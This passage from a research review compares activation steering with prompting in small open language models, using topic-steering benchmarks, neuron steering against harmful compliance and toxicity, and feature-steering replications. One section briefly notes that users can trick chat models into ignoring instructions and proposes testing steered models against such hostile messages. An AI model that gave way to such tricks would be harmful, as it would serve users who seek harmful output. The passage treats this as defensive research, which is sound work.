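Bhalla and colleagues chose ten topics that are easy to recognise in a reply, including coffee, chess, snow and yoga. They steered four models with up to eight billion parameters on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

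A strength of 10 means different things in different methods, so Bhalla and colleagues compared the size of the changes they produced:

$$\text{edit size}=\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations before and after steering. For an added vector, this is the same as Liu's dose relative to the length of the residual stream. In Gemma 2, readable examples about yoga had edit sizes from 0.3 to 0.9, although Liu found that text from Gemma models collapsed at about 0.31 when steered with single neurons. The safe dose evidently depends on the direction or the layer as well as on the model family.

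Two methods based on the vocabulary worked best overall, though ReFT-r1 rivalled them in Gemma 2. One used the logit lens in reverse, raising the score for "coffee" above every other word's and translating the result back into an activation. The other, the tuned lens, added a learned correction to the same calculation. These methods succeeded in about 50% and 60% of cases while keeping coherence within one point of the unsteered model's average. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than either.

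Linear probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy on training and test sentences, but they needed larger edits than the lenses and steered less well. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes and contrast directions learned accidental differences in their 200 pairs of sentences. The autoencoder features had inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labeled "coffee" might also respond to beans. In this study, passing activations through the autoencoder also introduced an error before any steering. Jørgensen and Hansen avoided this error by adding back the part of the activations that the autoencoder lost.

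Counting words gives the two lenses an advantage, because they work by making particular words more likely. It also means that some strange sentences count as successes, such as "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree," which was produced with an autoencoder feature for yoga. The researchers therefore tried three harder targets: religious language, gendered language, and replying in French. Prompting again generally did better, especially for French, where the logit lens could not be used because no short list of words represents a whole language. None of the other methods was consistent across models and targets.

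### Lost abilities and the comparison with fine-tuning

Neither benchmark measures whether steering a model towards coffee makes it worse at arithmetic. Wu, Xie and colleagues did measure such damage when they compared CANS with other methods. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, with the same capability score as before:

| Method | Complies with harmful requests | Capability | Writes toxic text | Capability |
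|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 15.50 | 74.48 | 19.17 | 74.48 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 8.00 | 74.12 | 4.50 | 73.91 |
| Contrast direction | 14.00 | 65.06 | 19.50 | 75.04 |
| Expert units (AurA) | 0.00 | 13.88 | 10.83 | 73.00 |
| CANS | 1.75 | 73.37 | 1.00 | 74.96 |

AurA scores perfectly on harmful requests, but the score is worthless because the model also loses nearly all its other abilities. AurA multiplies each unit's activation by $2-2A$, where $A$ is the chance that unwanted text activates the unit more than other text does. A perfect detector ($A=1$) is switched off, while a unit with $A=0.6$ keeps 80% of its activation. Refusals and harmful answers differ in topic, length and tone, so very many units may respond differently to the two, and weakening all of those units could easily ruin the model.

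The contrast direction also had little effect on either behaviour, which may be partly because of the stimuli. Wu, Xie and colleagues presented each pair of replies as options A and B and recorded activations at the last token of the contrast. Bhalla and colleagues found that averaging over all the tokens worked much better for their topics, because the relevant information could be anywhere in the sentence. A direction computed from choices between two letters also may not transfer well to ordinary replies.

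CANS did better than fine-tuning on both behaviours in this model, but the fine-tuning results may not be the best possible. Wu, Xie and colleagues used one set of training settings and stopped early if capability fell below that of CANS, or if unwanted behaviour became rarer than with CANS. In their toxicity experiment on Llama-2-7B, CANS raised capability from 36.48% to 37.89%. Fine-tuning would therefore have had to improve capability too in order to continue, and they reported its results after only three passes through the data. For refusals, they also trained only on the first words that signalled a refusal, rather than whole replies.

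More importantly, Wu, Xie and colleagues did not test whether a prompt such as "Refuse harmful requests and never use insults" would have worked as well. Their results are good evidence that accounting for damage improves neuron steering, but they don't show that neuron steering is the best choice.

A further test compared CANS with repeated fine-tuning over three successive changes to Llama-3.1-8B, making it less likely to give false answers, then less toxic, then more likely to refuse harmful requests. The model lost less capability over the three stages with CANS. CANS used the original model to estimate how much each neuron matters to ordinary text and reused that estimate at all three stages, so adding another behaviour required only new examples of that behaviour. This could save real work for someone who adjusts a model often.

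### Reliability from one input to the next

An average score can hide how steering affects individual prompts. Suppose a model apologises on 40 of 100 prompts before steering and 60 afterwards. Steering might have added 20 apologies and removed none, or added 45 and removed 25. Someone who deploys the model would want to know which happened, so researchers should report gains and losses separately, ideally for several kinds of prompt.

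*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a January 2026 replication of Anthropic's work on feature steering, used public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. It reproduced the basic result that changing a feature can change the topic of the output. But the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The paper concludes that such methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

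That conclusion seems right for the features the replication tested, but the replication didn't test Anthropic's model directly. Anthropic had steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger closed model, using autoencoders with up to about 34 million features, so the replication relied on the assumption that similar models learn similar features. But even Anthropic's demonstration shows why a visible effect is a weak test. When asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk". With a feature for transit infrastructure set to five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge", although the question hadn't mentioned a bridge.

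Other studies found large differences between tasks. Ernst and colleagues report that across six tasks in Llama 3.2, the accuracy of function vectors ranged from 0% to 92%, even at the best layer for each task, while the accuracy of sets of 64 optimised coordinates ranged from 74% to 98%. Optimising the intervention for each task raised average accuracy and reduced the differences between tasks. But the test questions had the same format as the training questions, so these figures don't show what would happen if a user asked for a capital city in the middle of a long conversation.

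Methods also transfer poorly from one behaviour to another. AurA, which was designed for toxicity, roughly halved toxic text in Qwen3-4B with modest side effects, but destroyed the model's abilities when used on harmful requests. H-Neurons removed nearly all false answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but slightly raised Qwen3-4B's rate of compliance with harmful requests, from 15.50% to 16.75%. A method that works for one behaviour may therefore fail for apologies, so researchers have to repeat the tests of strength and spillover.

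The same feature may need different strengths in different contexts. Bhalla and colleagues noticed that setting a feature to a constant could have very different effects on different tokens and prompts. For the lenses and autoencoders, they therefore set it to a multiple of the strongest feature's value at each token. This rule adjusts the feature's strength to the context but doesn't account for whether the feature is appropriate there, so an apology feature would be just as strong where no apology is due.

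### What steering offers that a prompt doesn't

Prompting works only if the model follows instructions. Bhalla and colleagues could not include a prompting baseline for GPT-2 small because it was never trained to do so. Instructions can also fail in a modern chat model if a user's message contradicts them or tricks the model into ignoring them. Steering doesn't depend on the model following instructions, so it might be more reliable.

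That advantage is plausible, but these comparisons don't test it. AxBench measures prompting with cooperative instructions, and Wu, Xie and colleagues used only direct harmful requests, without attempts to get around the model's refusals. A useful experiment would send the same hostile messages to a prompted model and a steered model, with the strengths of prompting and steering set so that the two models' ordinary replies are equally good. It should also test the two methods together, since someone who controls the model can use both.

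Developers can also adjust the strength of steering. In Qwen3-4B, raising the CANS budget from about 0.021 to 1.67 cut compliance with harmful requests from 10.00% to 1.75%, while capability fell by 0.68 points. A developer could choose any budget in between. A prompt can ask for "slightly more caution", but nobody knows in advance how much that phrase will change the model's behavior. However, stronger steering does not always have a larger effect. In Llama 3.2, changing a single coordinate by a larger amount sometimes did not.

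Steering is useful for research mainly because it tests a claim about a particular part of the model. If a feature represents coffee, raising it should make the model write more about coffee. Prompting the model to discuss coffee can't test this, however well the prompt works. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use steering to check labels they obtained from a collection of texts, since a feature that only seemed to represent baseball on one website would probably fail this test. The experiment can succeed even if prompting works better, as long as steering the feature works better than steering random ones.

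### How far the results extend to larger models

Almost all of the direct evidence on how steering compares with prompting comes from small open models. AxBench tests models of up to nine billion parameters, Bhalla and colleagues test models of up to eight billion, and the CANS comparison uses models of four to eight billion. Researchers chose these models partly because they could read and change every activation and, for some models, use public autoencoders.

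Steering works in larger models, including the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the LocUS study and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's score on a test of social bias by strengthening a feature for neutrality and impartiality. But these results don't compare steering with a good prompt at equal quality.

The advantage of prompting could well grow with model size, because larger models tend to follow complicated instructions better. But larger models might also have cleaner features that are easier to steer. Comparing prompts, trained directions and sparse coordinates on AxBench's instructions, across several sizes of one recent open model, would show which effect is stronger.
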